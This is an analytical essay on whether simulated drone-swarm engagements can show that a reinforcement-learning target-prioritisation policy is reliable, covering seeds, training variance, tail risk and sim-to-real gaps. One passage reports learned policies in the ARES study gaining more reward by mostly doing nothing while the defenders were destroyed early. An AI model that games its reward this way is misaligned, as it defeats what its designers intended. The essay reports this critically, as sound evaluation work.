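# How far simulated swarm engagements can show that a learned defence policy is reliable

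## The claim that a learned defence policy is better, and what it assumes

A drone swarm attack sends many small uncrewed aircraft at a site at once. The defenders usually have fewer effectors (devices that try to stop drones) than there are drones, so a person or a program must keep choosing which drone each effector should target next. The choice must be made quickly and from imperfect sensor readings. Engineers have traditionally written a rule for it by hand, such as ranking drones by their distance from whatever the site has to protect. Researchers now also use reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, to find the rule. Several groups report, mostly from simulated attacks, that the learned rule beats the hand-written one. How much trust such a result justifies at a real site depends on a chain of assumptions, some easy to check and some very hard.

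### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

A policy is the rule that turns what the defence observes into an action. Papers call a policy written by hand a heuristic or a baseline. In reinforcement learning, a training program produces the policy instead. The University of Luxembourg, where a team trains drone swarms to intercept other swarms, describes this as a model trying actions in a simulated environment and learning from the results.

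During training, the policy receives an observation (say, the estimated positions of all the drones) and outputs an action, which at first is more or less random. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a number called the reward, which is high when things went well for the defence and low when they went badly. After many rounds, the training program adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more probable, and the process repeats. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and adjusting the policy means changing those numbers. The designer chooses the reward, which is the only information the training program has about what the defence is for, so a mistake in the reward can end up in the policy.

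The simulator is a program that calculates how drones, sensors and effectors would behave. An episode is one simulated attack from start to finish. Training needs a very large number of attempts, most of them poor at the start, and nobody can stage that many attacks with real drones. In *ARES*, a paper on a simulator for counter-drone training, Honhaga, Do and colleagues (2025) call the high cost of real-life tests a critical difficulty even for judging existing defences.

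In a simulated attack, random draws determine such things as where the drones start, which way they fly and whether a shot stops its target. A computer generates these draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. A scenario seed fixes the draws of a test attack, so a researcher can compare two policies much more cleanly by putting both through exactly the same attack. A training seed fixes the draws of a training run, such as the initial numbers in the network and the actions the policy tries early on. Running the same training program again with a different training seed gives a different learned policy, which may be better or worse.

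### A learned policy for choosing which drone to stop

In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained one policy to direct a whole group of effectors. The study is a useful running example because it has a clear design and public code, and because Palmas moves from reporting simulated scores to expressing hopes about real defence, as is common in this literature.

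The simulated site is a box 200 metres long, 200 metres wide and 50 metres high. It contains three protected zones of unequal value and four effectors, all in the same positions in every episode. Fifty drones enter from one side. They differ in speed, size and explosive power, and each flies towards its own target in straight segments with random turning points. The fastest could cross the box in under seven seconds. An effector needs time to turn and must wait half a second between shots. The closer a shot passes to a drone, the more likely it is to stop it. The policy receives positions, sizes and explosive classes with random errors added.

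Ten times per simulated second, the policy picks a drone for each effector. With four effectors and fifty drones, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible combinations. The network that makes the choice is small by current standards. Judging from the diagram on the project page, the part that selects actions has roughly 27,000 adjustable parameters and 200 outputs, one for each pairing of an effector with a drone.

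The study trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that runs the current policy, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and raises or lowers that action's probability accordingly. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. With a limit of 0.15, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 15% more probable than it was before the update, which keeps a lucky run of episodes from changing the policy too much. The limit began at 0.15 and shrank to 0.025 during training. The study also used action masking, which removes from the list of options any drone that has already struck or that an effector has already stopped. Training converged roughly ten times faster with the mask, because the policy did not have to learn by trial and error that choosing those drones is useless.

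Training ran for 80 million steps, on 32 copies of the simulator in parallel. If each step is one tick of the simulator's clock, that is about three months of uninterrupted simulated attack. The reward depended only on damage to the zones, measured as a share of the damage that would occur if every drone reached its target.

The test compared the learned policy with a hand-written rule that ranks drones by their distance from the zones, the value of the zones and the drones' explosive power. It also included a policy that chose targets at random, as a lower baseline. Each policy ran for 100 episodes on each of five seeds, 500 in total, with new starting positions, drone types, targets and flight paths. Going by this description, the five seeds determine the scenarios.

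Two versions of the paper exist, with different numbers. The project page still carries those of version 1.

| Average damage | Hand-written rule | Learned policy | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50.34% | 41.30% | 18% |
| Version 2 | 52.14% | 40.70% | 22% |

The learned policy's advantage over the rule is 9.0 percentage points in version 1 and 11.4 in version 2. The rule's average changed by almost two points between versions, although a rule needs no training. How much chance can move such averages is a statistical question. Version 2 also compares the share of time the effectors spent tracking a drone (66.8% against 53.3%) and their weapon use (63.3% against 55.0%). The results table reports only averages.

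If 100% stands for the worst case, as it does in the reward, then the learned policy still let through about two fifths of the damage the swarm could have done. That is less than the rule let through, but whether it is low enough depends on how much damage the site's owner can accept, and the study sets no such limit.

Palmas draws rather broad conclusions from these results. The paper credits the learned policy with "policy stability" and with adaptability, meaning that it responds quickly, without retraining, to changes in the attackers' paths, density and layout. Every episode contained fifty drones, so the results give little support to the claim about density. According to the project page, the results "validate the use of reinforcement learning" and show that it is a superior solution for complex defence under uncertainty, with a viable path into real defence systems.

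Palmas proposes using the policy for decision support, without giving it control of the effectors. The policy would give a human operator a ranked list of targets or a threat score for each drone, and the operator would approve or change the choice. This is a sensible precaution, but the study tested a different system. Its 500 episodes had no operator, and the simulator carried out every choice of the policy immediately. The fastest drones cross the whole area in seven seconds, so an operator who needs two seconds to confirm a recommendation would change the damage figures. An operator who overrules good advice would also change them. The study does not estimate either effect.

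The paper is more cautious in its list of further work needed before real use. The list includes better robustness to sensor noise, and tests with gaps in detection and with attacks that include decoys, stealthy drones or coordinated groups. It also includes ways to explain the policy's decisions, settings with several cooperating defenders, and field validation in a test bed or live trial with human operators. Most of these items are conditions under which nobody yet knows how the policy performs.

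### Three conclusions from one result

Someone who reads that a learned policy cut average damage by 22% could come away with any of the following beliefs:

- The simulator result: this policy scores better than this rule in this simulator.
- The field advantage: the policy would also score better than the rule against real attacks on a real site.
- Field reliability: at a real site, under stated conditions, the policy would keep losses below a stated limit with a known and high probability.

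The 500 episodes are direct evidence only for the simulator result, and any broader conclusion needs further assumptions and evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study of test scores in machine learning, explains how to support such a conclusion. It takes from the theory of educational and psychological testing the view that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The researcher has to set out the conditions under which that interpretation would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A more general conclusion requires stronger conditions, which need more evidence. The same average of 40.70% can therefore be excellent evidence for the simulator result and very weak evidence for field reliability, even if the experiment contains no errors.

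A learned policy can also have a field advantage without being reliable in the field. If both of Palmas's averages held exactly in the field, the learned policy would have a clear advantage, but it would still be unreliable for any owner who cannot tolerate losing a fifth of what the site protects, because average losses would be twice that. A learned policy can also be reliable without having an advantage, if both policies keep losses within the owner's limit and the learned one does no better than the other.

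People can easily mistake a successful flight test for evidence that a learned controller is better than a classical one. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned controller that carried out interceptions in real flight, guided by a camera. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation that the controller works outside the computer. But the paper acknowledges that the classical controllers the learned one beat in simulation never flew, so the flights are no evidence that it is better in the field. The classical controllers might have worked just as well.

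### The premises that connect them

Six premises lead from a simulator result to the wider conclusions.

| Premise | What has to hold | Which conclusions need it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound statistics | The difference in scores is larger than chance would produce | All three |
| A suitable measure | The score reflects the losses the defender cares about | Field advantage and field reliability |
| A fair comparison | The hand-written rule is about as good as a competent engineer would make it | Field advantage |
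| Representative scenarios | The test attacks resemble the ones the site would face, in kind and in frequency | Field advantage and field reliability |
| Adequate sensor and physical models | Simulated sensors, drones and effectors behave enough like real ones | Field advantage and field reliability |
| A realistic attacker | The simulated drones respond to the defence as a real opponent would | Field advantage and field reliability |

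A fair comparison tests the learned policy against the best rule available, because the defender wants to know whether to replace that rule. Beating a poor rule doesn't help the defender decide this, even though the policy might beat it again in the field.

Strengthening one of these premises does not make up for weakness in another. Running 50,000 episodes instead of 500 would improve the statistics but not the other five premises, because every additional episode comes from the same simulator, with the same sensor errors and the same kind of attacker. Overlooking this is perhaps the easiest mistake to make when reading such studies, because a large number of episodes looks thorough.

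Errors in the simulator may matter less for a comparison than for an absolute score. If real effectors miss more often than simulated ones, both policies will do worse, and the better one may well stay ahead. A field advantage can therefore be easier to support than field reliability. But the learned policy trained for 80 million steps in the same simulator that later tested it, and training rewarded anything that worked there, including habits that depend on peculiarities of the program. A rule based on general considerations about distance and value had far less opportunity to pick up such habits. Simulator errors can therefore hurt the learned policy more than the rule, and part of the measured advantage may disappear in the field.

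Honhaga and colleagues compared learned policies with a hand-written rule in two scenarios. In the larger one, three defending vehicles, each with a gun and a laser, faced five drones. The learned policies collected more reward than the rule but did not survive longer, although survival was a main objective. Policies earned a higher total reward by doing nothing more often than anything else, even though the drones then destroyed the defenders early. Judged by reward alone, the learned policies would have seemed clearly better. Palmas's main measure is less prone to this problem because it counts damage directly. Its two supporting measures, tracking time and weapon use, correlated only weakly with damage across episodes, so improvements in them are poor evidence that the zones are safer.

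When a simulator's sensor and physical models are inadequate, a policy can perform differently in the physical world than it did in simulation. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on the future of drone computing, traces the gap to things the simulator leaves out, such as wind and sensor noise, and to subtler ones such as lighting and surface textures. Measuring the gap requires at least some physical tests as well as simulated scores.

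### The same step in other studies

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) set a different task from Palmas and did several things more thoroughly. In their simulator, three pursuer drones, each with a net below it, try to catch a single agile drone, the evader, within ten seconds and without crashing. Both sides learn by self-play, in which each trains against frozen copies of the other. Half of the training episodes use the opponent's latest policy, and the other half use its older policies from a growing pool, with harder opponents chosen more often. Without the pool, a policy tends to learn to beat its current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. Each side trained for 5 billion steps, and training both took about five and a half hours in total on one computer with a single graphics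 card.

They tested every pursuer policy against every evader policy, with 10,000 episodes per pairing. Against the strongest learned evader, the learned pursuers made a catch in 88.4% of episodes, while the best of three hand-written rules did so in 20.0%. Against an evader that followed a simple hand-written rule, the figures were 88.1% and 71.9%. The learned pursuers' lead over the same hand-written pursuer rule was therefore 68 points or 16, depending on the evader.

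The choice of rules also explains some of this gap. One of the three came from earlier work with a single pursuer and has no way to keep pursuers apart. Against the strongest evader, about 70% of its episodes ended in a crash. Gavin and Bronz acknowledged this and added a version with collision avoidance. The 20.0% and 71.9% figures come from that version.

Over 10,000 episodes, chance variation in the test attacks is very unlikely to change a catch rate of 88% by as much as one percentage point. The simulator result is therefore about as firm as such results get for the particular policies Gavin and Bronz trained. They acknowledge that performance in the field is less certain. Their policies receive the true position and velocity of every drone, because the study leaves out detection and position estimation. The arena has no obstacles, and the evader must stay in a smaller volume at its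 centre. Gavin and Bronz call these strong assumptions that affect the practical relevance of the results, and conclude that the policies, "evaluated only in simulation", may behave differently in the real world because of sensor noise, unmodelled dynamics and disturbances.

Similar gaps appear across the field, though researchers differ in how openly they discuss them. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) reports interception rates at least 30% higher on average when training uses a realistic rather than a simplified model of the drone's flight. Its intruder flies at constant speed and never leaves the interceptor's field of view, the sensors make no errors, and hardware tests are left to future work. In *UC-PSRO* (2026), a study of planning against adversarial swarms, all ranges, speeds, kill probabilities and maps are placeholders chosen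 for ease of simulation, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about real air defence. Comertler, Bora and Cetin (2026), in *Dogfight Simulation of Autonomous Swarm UAVs Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that multi-agent deep reinforcement learning can improve the effectiveness and survivability of swarms in a conflict zone, but the only support in their abstract is that the learned policies won 85% of simulated fights against a hand-written rule.

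Some researchers have begun to test learned policies partly in real flight. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, flew a real pursuer against a simulated evader in an indoor arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres. The pursuer's policy was trained in simulation and received no further training before the flight. A motion-capture system tracked the real drone 200 times a second, with an accuracy that no outdoor sensor is likely to match. The flight therefore tested the physical model of the pursuer, but not the sensor model or the attacker's simulated behaviour.

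## What random seeds and repeated episodes can show

Even to conclude only that one policy scores better than another in one simulator, researchers need a difference larger than chance would produce. Chance affects several parts of a study, and repeating one part averages out only the chance variation in that part. Running five hundred episodes can give a fairly precise estimate of one trained network's average score, but it doesn't show how well another network from the same training program would score.

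### Where chance enters

Some attacks are harder to stop than others, and the scenario seed determines which attacks are used to test a policy. Within an episode, chance also determines whether each shot stops its drone and how large each sensor error is, so the same attack can cause different amounts of damage against the same policy. Researchers can separate these two effects by running each attack several times with fresh random draws for the shots and sensors. Differences among the repeats come from chance within the episode, and any further differences between attacks come from the attacks themselves. The distinction matters little for estimating an average, because running more episodes reduces the error from both sources.

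Running more test episodes doesn't show how much the results depend on the training seed. Each training run produces one network, and if a lucky seed made that network unusually good, the results of every test episode will reflect it. Only further training runs with other seeds can show how much the networks differ.

Researchers usually train with many combinations of settings, such as the size of the network or of each update, and report the combination that scores best. This search is called a hyperparameter sweep, and the best score is usually due partly to good settings and partly to luck.

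How much training variation matters depends on the claim. An owner who plans to install one trained network needs to know how that network performs, which can be measured over many episodes. A researcher who claims that reinforcement learning beats the hand-written rule is describing a method that produces a different network each time it is run, so testing the claim takes many training runs as well as many episodes. Owners may need the broader claim too. The zones and effectors in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* never move, so a site with a different layout would probably need a new training run, and nobody could know in advance whether that run would turn out better or worse than usual.

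Papers often don't specify which kind of seed they mean. The five seeds in Palmas's test were probably not five training runs, as a reader who knows the reinforcement learning literature might assume, because the hand-written rule, which needs no training, also ran on five seeds. Palmas does not state how many times the training program ran but refers throughout to a single agent, so all 500 episodes most likely tested one network.

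### Why more episodes cannot replace more training runs

Suppose a researcher trains K networks and tests each of them in n episodes. Let s_train be the standard deviation of the networks' true average scores, and s_episode the standard deviation of the scores that one network gets in different episodes. If every episode uses a fresh attack, the variance of the overall average is

s_train²/K + s_episode²/(Kn)

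The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the measured average typically falls from the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured average. Such intervals contain the true average in about 95% of studies, provided the spreads are right.

Palmas plots the distribution of damage but gives no standard deviation, so the following values are only illustrative. If s_train is 5 percentage points of damage and s_episode is 15, one training run with 500 episodes gives a variance of 25 + 0.45 and a standard error of about 5.0 points. Ignoring training variation would give a standard error of 0.67 points, making the result seem more than seven times as precise as it is.

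| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 1.3 |

Running a hundred times as many episodes leaves the standard error unchanged, while dividing the original 500 episodes among twenty networks cuts it by about three quarters. The extra computation goes into training the networks. The formula also needs a correction if all the networks face the same set of attacks, because an unusually hard set raises the damage recorded for every network, and training more networks does not average that out.

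### The rule's average moved between versions

The two versions of Palmas's paper provide a small test of how far chance can move an average. Average damage under the hand-written rule rose by 1.80 points from version 1 to version 2, although the stated protocol stayed the same. At least one of the simulator, the rule and the seeds must have changed, because otherwise the two averages would have been identical.

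If the seeds were the only change, the two averages come from independent samples of 500 attacks each. The standard error of their difference is s_episode × √(2/500), or about 0.063 × s_episode, where s_episode is the standard deviation between episodes. For the 1.80-point difference to lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero, that standard deviation must be at least about 14.5 points.

Whether the spread is that large depends on where the drones aim, and Palmas's wording allows two readings. As a rough assumption, each drone has an independent 50% chance of getting through. If all fifty drones aim at the three zones, the damage share would have a standard deviation of around 9 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the shift of 1.80. If they aim anywhere in the 100 by 200 metre target area, only about eleven of them (22%) would be heading for a zone, and those would account for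 all the damage. The standard deviation would then be around 17 points, and a shift of 1.80 would not be unusual. Palmas does not explain the change, and its cause is unknown.

### Running both policies through the same attacks

Researchers can often compare two policies more precisely, without running more episodes, by giving both the same attacks and analysing the difference in damage for each attack. An attack with many fast drones heading for the most valuable zone is hard for either policy to defend against. Subtracting one policy's damage from the other's removes much of this shared difficulty, so the remaining difference mostly reflects the policies. Statisticians call this a paired comparison.

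For a single attack, the variance of the difference in damage between the two policies is s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B, where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each policy's damage and ρ is the correlation between the two policies' damage. If both standard deviations are 15 points and each policy faces 500 attacks, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.95 points with independent samples, and 0.42 points with identical attacks and a correlation of 0.8. Independent samples would need five times as many episodes to reach the same precision. Using identical attacks does not reduce the standard error if the correlation is zero.

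Pairing is straightforward in Palmas's simulator because the drones' paths are fixed in advance and do not respond to the defence. The shots are harder to match. Once the two policies aim at different drones, the same random draw may decide a different shot under each. It is therefore good practice to use separate streams of random numbers for the attack and the shots, which at least keeps the attack the same.

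Palmas evaluated all policies under "identical simulation conditions", which may or may not mean identical attacks, and did not report the differences for individual attacks. Whether the attacks were identical matters for the puzzle of the moving average. Between versions, the rule got worse by 1.80 points while the learned policy got better by 0.60, so the gap grew by 2.4 points. A harder set of attacks would normally hurt both. Suppose each policy's results had a standard deviation of 15 points, the policies faced the same attacks within each version, and their results had a correlation of 0.8. The change in the gap would then be four standard errors, far too large for chance, and a change in the simulator, the rule or the network would be the more likely cause. If the policies faced independently drawn attacks, the change would be less than two standard errors, and new seeds alone could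 account for it.

Pairing does nothing about training variation, since both policies can face identical attacks and the learned one can still come from a lucky run.

### How much training runs differ

Much of the evidence on training variation comes from simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a program ten times on HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. They used trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of the algorithm that Palmas used, and changed only the random seed. When they divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A significance test, averaged over the whole of training, gave a p-value of 0.0016, even though the groups differed only in their seeds. A p-value is the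 probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.

The HalfCheetah example does not show how often groups of runs from the same algorithm differ by chance. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of these splits will show a large difference. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured the frequency by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 training runs of one algorithm and counting how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% found a difference. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, was wrong about 10% of the time. Small groups therefore produce false differences somewhat more often than the nominal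 rate, though much less often than the HalfCheetah example might suggest.

Comparisons based on few runs also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm with five runs each and found no significant difference (p = 0.1). They then used a power analysis to calculate how likely the test was to detect a difference. If the variants really differed by as much as the averages suggested, the test would miss the difference 51% of the time with five runs each and 19% of the time with ten. With ten runs each, they did find a significant difference (p = 0.0037). A power analysis needs an estimate of the spread between runs, and estimates from a handful of runs tend to be too low. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the spread from at least 20 runs and using more runs in the final comparison than the calculated number.

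The same calculation applies to a drone defence, where only the learned side varies between training runs because the hand-written rule is fixed. If s_train is 5 points and there are enough episodes to make episode noise negligible, about ten training runs give an 80% chance of detecting a true average advantage of 5 points. For an advantage of 11 points, four runs are enough.

The value of s_train differs between tasks, so a value from one task can't be assumed for another. Henderson and colleagues ran proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm Palmas used, five times on each of several tasks. The 95% interval for the average score extended about 37% either side of the average on HalfCheetah, but only about 5% on Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop. Scores also depend on how the algorithm is programmed. Three published programs for trust region policy optimisation,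 with the same settings, averaged about 1,940, 830 and 200 points on HalfCheetah. A claim about "reinforcement learning" or "proximal policy optimisation" is therefore a claim about a particular program with particular settings.

More recently, *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) recommended even more runs, concluding that researchers should not rely on bootstrap confidence intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs for each algorithm on each task. It notes that highly cited papers commonly use one, three or five. To test the intervals, Jordan and colleagues first approximated the true averages by running eight algorithms on fourteen small tasks, about 334,000 times for each pair. They then drew 1,000 artificial studies of each of several sizes from these results and counted how often the studies' bootstrap intervals missed the true average. The intervals from small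 studies missed it too often under some ways of weighting the tasks.

A study of one drone defence may not need 100 runs. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, on a score that combined many tasks. Comparing one learned method with one rule in one simulator is easier, and they note that it takes fewer runs to distinguish averages that are further apart. Their warning about intervals from a few runs still applies.

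Jordan and colleagues also discuss the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to use fewer runs. It discards the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme results have little effect on it. Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean for anyone who wants an algorithm that works reliably, because the discarded scores include the worst failures. A defender has the same reason to include those failures in the average.

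Some researchers now run far more than five seeds when training takes little compute. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, report averages and 95% bootstrap intervals over 50 seeds for a treatment-planning task on a five-by-five grid. A swarm simulator needs more compute than a small grid, but repeating the training can still be practical. At the speed Gavin and Bronz reported for their interception game, ten repetitions would take a little over two days.

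### Choosing the best of many runs

Palmas used a hyperparameter sweep to find the most effective configuration but does not give the number of configurations tried or describe the attacks used to compare them. Both affect how much of the best configuration's score is due to luck.

If a sweep covers ten equally good configurations, with one training run for each and a training spread of 5 points, luck alone would give the best run about 7.7 points less damage than a typical run. The winning network would keep this advantage on new attacks, but a researcher who trained again with the same settings and a new seed should expect a typical network, about 7.7 points worse. Testing only the winner of a sweep can therefore measure that network's performance accurately while overstating how well the training method usually performs.

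Luck in the episodes used to choose a network can also inflate its score. If each network played 100 episodes with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the highest-scoring of ten equally good networks would look about 2.3 points better than it is. This part of the advantage disappears on new attacks. Researchers can avoid counting it by choosing the network on one set of scenario seeds and reporting its results on another.

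Henderson and colleagues criticise the related habit of running an algorithm several times and reporting only the top few runs. They allow one exception, when selecting seeds is explicitly part of the algorithm. A defence developer could reasonably train ten networks and install the best, but the selection is then part of the method. Measuring how well the method works would require repeating the whole procedure several times, training ten new networks each time.

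### What a large gap establishes

For the network that Palmas tested, the gap of 11.4 points is too big for these worries to matter, and this can be shown without knowing the spread between episodes. Damage must lie between 0% and 100%, so a policy that averages near 50% cannot have a standard deviation above about 50 points, which it would reach only if every attack destroyed either everything or nothing. Even then, with 500 independent episodes for each policy, the standard error of the gap would be 3.1 points, and the gap would be more than three and a half times as large. Version 1's gap of 9.0 points would still be nearly three standard errors. If Palmas tested the network on attacks that were not used to choose it, the network almost certainly beats the rule on attacks drawn in this way.

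The reply is weaker for the method. With the illustrative training spread of 5 points and one training run, the 95% interval for the method's average advantage is about 1.5 to 21.4 points, which barely excludes zero. The interval would include zero if the spread were above about 5.8 points, and selection in the sweep would weaken the case further. The spread can't be estimated from one run. The two versions might provide a hint, since the learned policy's averages differ by only 0.60 points between them. If Palmas retrained the network between versions, training may vary little in this simulator, although two runs are a very small sample. If Palmas tested the same network again, the small difference is not evidence of how much training varies.

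Jordan and colleagues recommend presenting results from too few runs as demonstrations of possible outcomes. By that standard, Palmas showed that this training program can produce a network that beats this rule in this simulator. If ten new training runs, with the settings fixed beforehand, gave a similar average gap on new attacks and differed from one another by only a few points, the result would apply to the training method, and someone who trained again in the same simulator could expect to beat the same rule by a similar margin.

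## What averages and standard deviations hide

A policy's reliability depends on how often losses exceed the site owner's limit. The averages for the two policies would not show this even if Palmas had run a million episodes and knew both exactly. On the project page, Palmas mentions also tracking the standard deviation to assess stability, but that does not show how often losses exceed the limit either.

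A low average means that total losses over many attacks are small, and a small standard deviation means that damage varies little between attacks. A policy that lost exactly 60% of the site's value in every attack would have a standard deviation of zero, but it would fail every time for an owner whose limit is 50%.

### Two invented policies

Suppose damage runs from 0 to 100. Under policy A, it is normally distributed with a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 12. Under policy B, damage in 95% of attacks is normally distributed with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 6, but in the other 5% the damage is 95.

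B's mean is 0.95 × 38 + 0.05 × 95 = 40.85, more than 11 points below A's. Variation among the good attacks adds 0.95 × 6² = 34.2 to B's variance, and the gap between good and bad attacks adds 0.95 × 0.05 × (95 − 38)² = 154.3, so B's standard deviation is about 13.7.

B therefore has a clearly better average than A and only a slightly larger spread. But it loses more than 90 in one attack in 20, compared with about one in 1,300 for A. The standard deviation reveals little of this risk, because it can be the same for a policy whose results always vary somewhat and one that is very consistent apart from occasional disasters.

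The two means are close to those Palmas reports for the hand-written rule and the learned policy. Everything else is invented, and there is no evidence that Palmas's learned policy behaves like B.

### What a fitted bell curve assumes

Palmas describes the results on the project page with Gaussian fits, or bell curves fitted to the episode outcomes. The mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve, including the tail that describes extreme results. Every bell curve puts about one result in 740 more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 32,000 more than four above it. Anyone who estimates the risk of disaster from the curve is therefore relying on the assumed bell shape rather than on the worst episodes.

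If damage under B followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, it would exceed 90 in about one attack in 5,800, nearly 300 times less often than it actually does. For A, the bell curve gives the correct rate, one in 1,300. Someone comparing the two curves would conclude that B is the safer policy.

Bell curves fit best when a result is the sum of many small, independent contributions. Damage from a swarm may not fit this description, because many drones can get through together once the effectors fall behind. Single hits also differ greatly in how much damage they do. Palmas gives the three zones values of 2, 5 and 10, and the hand-written rule scores explosive power from 1 to 3. If the damage calculation uses the same scale for power, a drone with the highest power does 15 times as much damage in the most valuable zone as a drone with the lowest power does in the least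 valuable one.

Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, we can tell rather little about the tail from the mean m and standard deviation s. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of reaching a limit L above the mean is at most s²/(s² + (L − m)²). With B's values and a limit of 90, this is 7.2%, so a policy with this mean and standard deviation could lose 90 in as many as one attack in 14, or never. If only the mean is known, the bound is m/L, which is 45% for the learned policy's average of 40.70. Palmas's plot of the damage distribution presumably rules out anything so extreme, but the paper does not state how many of the 500 episodes ended in severe damage.

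Distributions with a small, very bad group do occur in reinforcement learning. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, many times on a small navigation task, and about 5% of the runs performed very badly. A sample of ten runs had about a 60% chance of including none of these, and a researcher who drew such a sample would overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. The same arithmetic applies to B, although its distribution describes attacks on one trained policy rather than training runs. Ten episodes with B would include no disaster about 60% of the time.

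### Measuring the tail directly

The most direct measure is the failure probability, the share of attacks in which damage D exceeds the owner's limit L:

p = P(D > L)

Structural engineers use an equivalent definition. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), they define a function that is zero or negative whenever the system has failed, then calculate the probability of failure. For a defended site, the function could be L − D, where L is the damage limit and D is the damage, so damage exactly at the limit counts as failure.

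The 90% quantile of damage is the level that damage stays at or below in 90% of attacks. The owner does not have to set a damage limit to use it, but it does not depend on how bad the remaining 10% are. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, accounts for this by averaging the damage over a chosen share of attacks, such as the worst 5%.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean damage | 52 | 40.85 |
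| Standard deviation | 12 | 13.7 |
| Probability of damage above 60 | 25% | 5% |
| Probability of damage above 90 | 0.08% | 5% |
| 90% quantile | 67 | 48 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 73 | 73 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 77 | 95 |

Policy B is more reliable than A for an owner with a limit of 60 but less reliable for an owner with a limit of 90, and the order changes at about 72. B looks better at the 90% quantile because its disasters all lie beyond it. Even a comparison by conditional value at risk depends on the share chosen, because the two policies are almost equal over the worst 10% and far apart over the worst 5%. Researchers should therefore fix the limit or the share before they see the results, preferably with someone who knows what the site can survive.

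Tail measures also use less data than averages do. The worst 5% of 500 episodes is 25, and the worst 1% is five.

### What a test without failures can show

A test may contain no failures at all, and that still leaves some room for a failure probability above zero. If a policy fails in a share p of attacks, the probability that n independent episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

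(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With 500 episodes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%, or one attack in 167. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free episodes. A single failure in n episodes raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim takes about 4,700 episodes. These tests take little compute in a simulator like Palmas's, where even the slowest drones cross the box in a few hundred steps. Three thousand episodes would take roughly 1% of the 80 million steps used in training.

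The rule also helps when nobody has set a damage limit. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.6% of further attacks drawn in the same way will do more damage than the worst of 500 independent episodes. If Palmas had reported the highest damage in the test, readers could have compared it with their own limits.

These bounds hold only if the episodes are independent, so running one attack ten times does not count as ten episodes. The bounds also apply only to the network tested.

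Above all, the bound holds only for attacks drawn from the simulator's distribution and played out by its rules. Suppose a policy always fails against one type of attack, which the simulator generates once in 10,000 episodes. A test of 3,000 episodes would probably contain no failure, and the bound of one in 1,000 would be correct. But at a site where one attack in ten is of that type, the policy would fail a tenth of the time. The simulator can also be wrong about which attacks cause failure. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that failures found in a simulator often do not carry over to the real system. It uses a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, and reports finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods of choosing tests.

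### Percentages give small and large attacks equal weight

Palmas's reward expresses damage as a percentage of the most the swarm could have done in that episode. This keeps rewards on the same scale, but averaging the percentages gives a small attack as much weight as a large one.

A policy can have a lower average percentage loss than another yet lose more value in total. Suppose a small attack could destroy 20 units of value and a large one 200. One policy loses 2 units (10%) in the small attack and 140 (70%) in the large one, for an average of 40%. Another loses 12 units (60%) in the small attack and 80 (40%) in the large one, for an average of 50%. In total, the first policy loses 142 units and the second loses 92.

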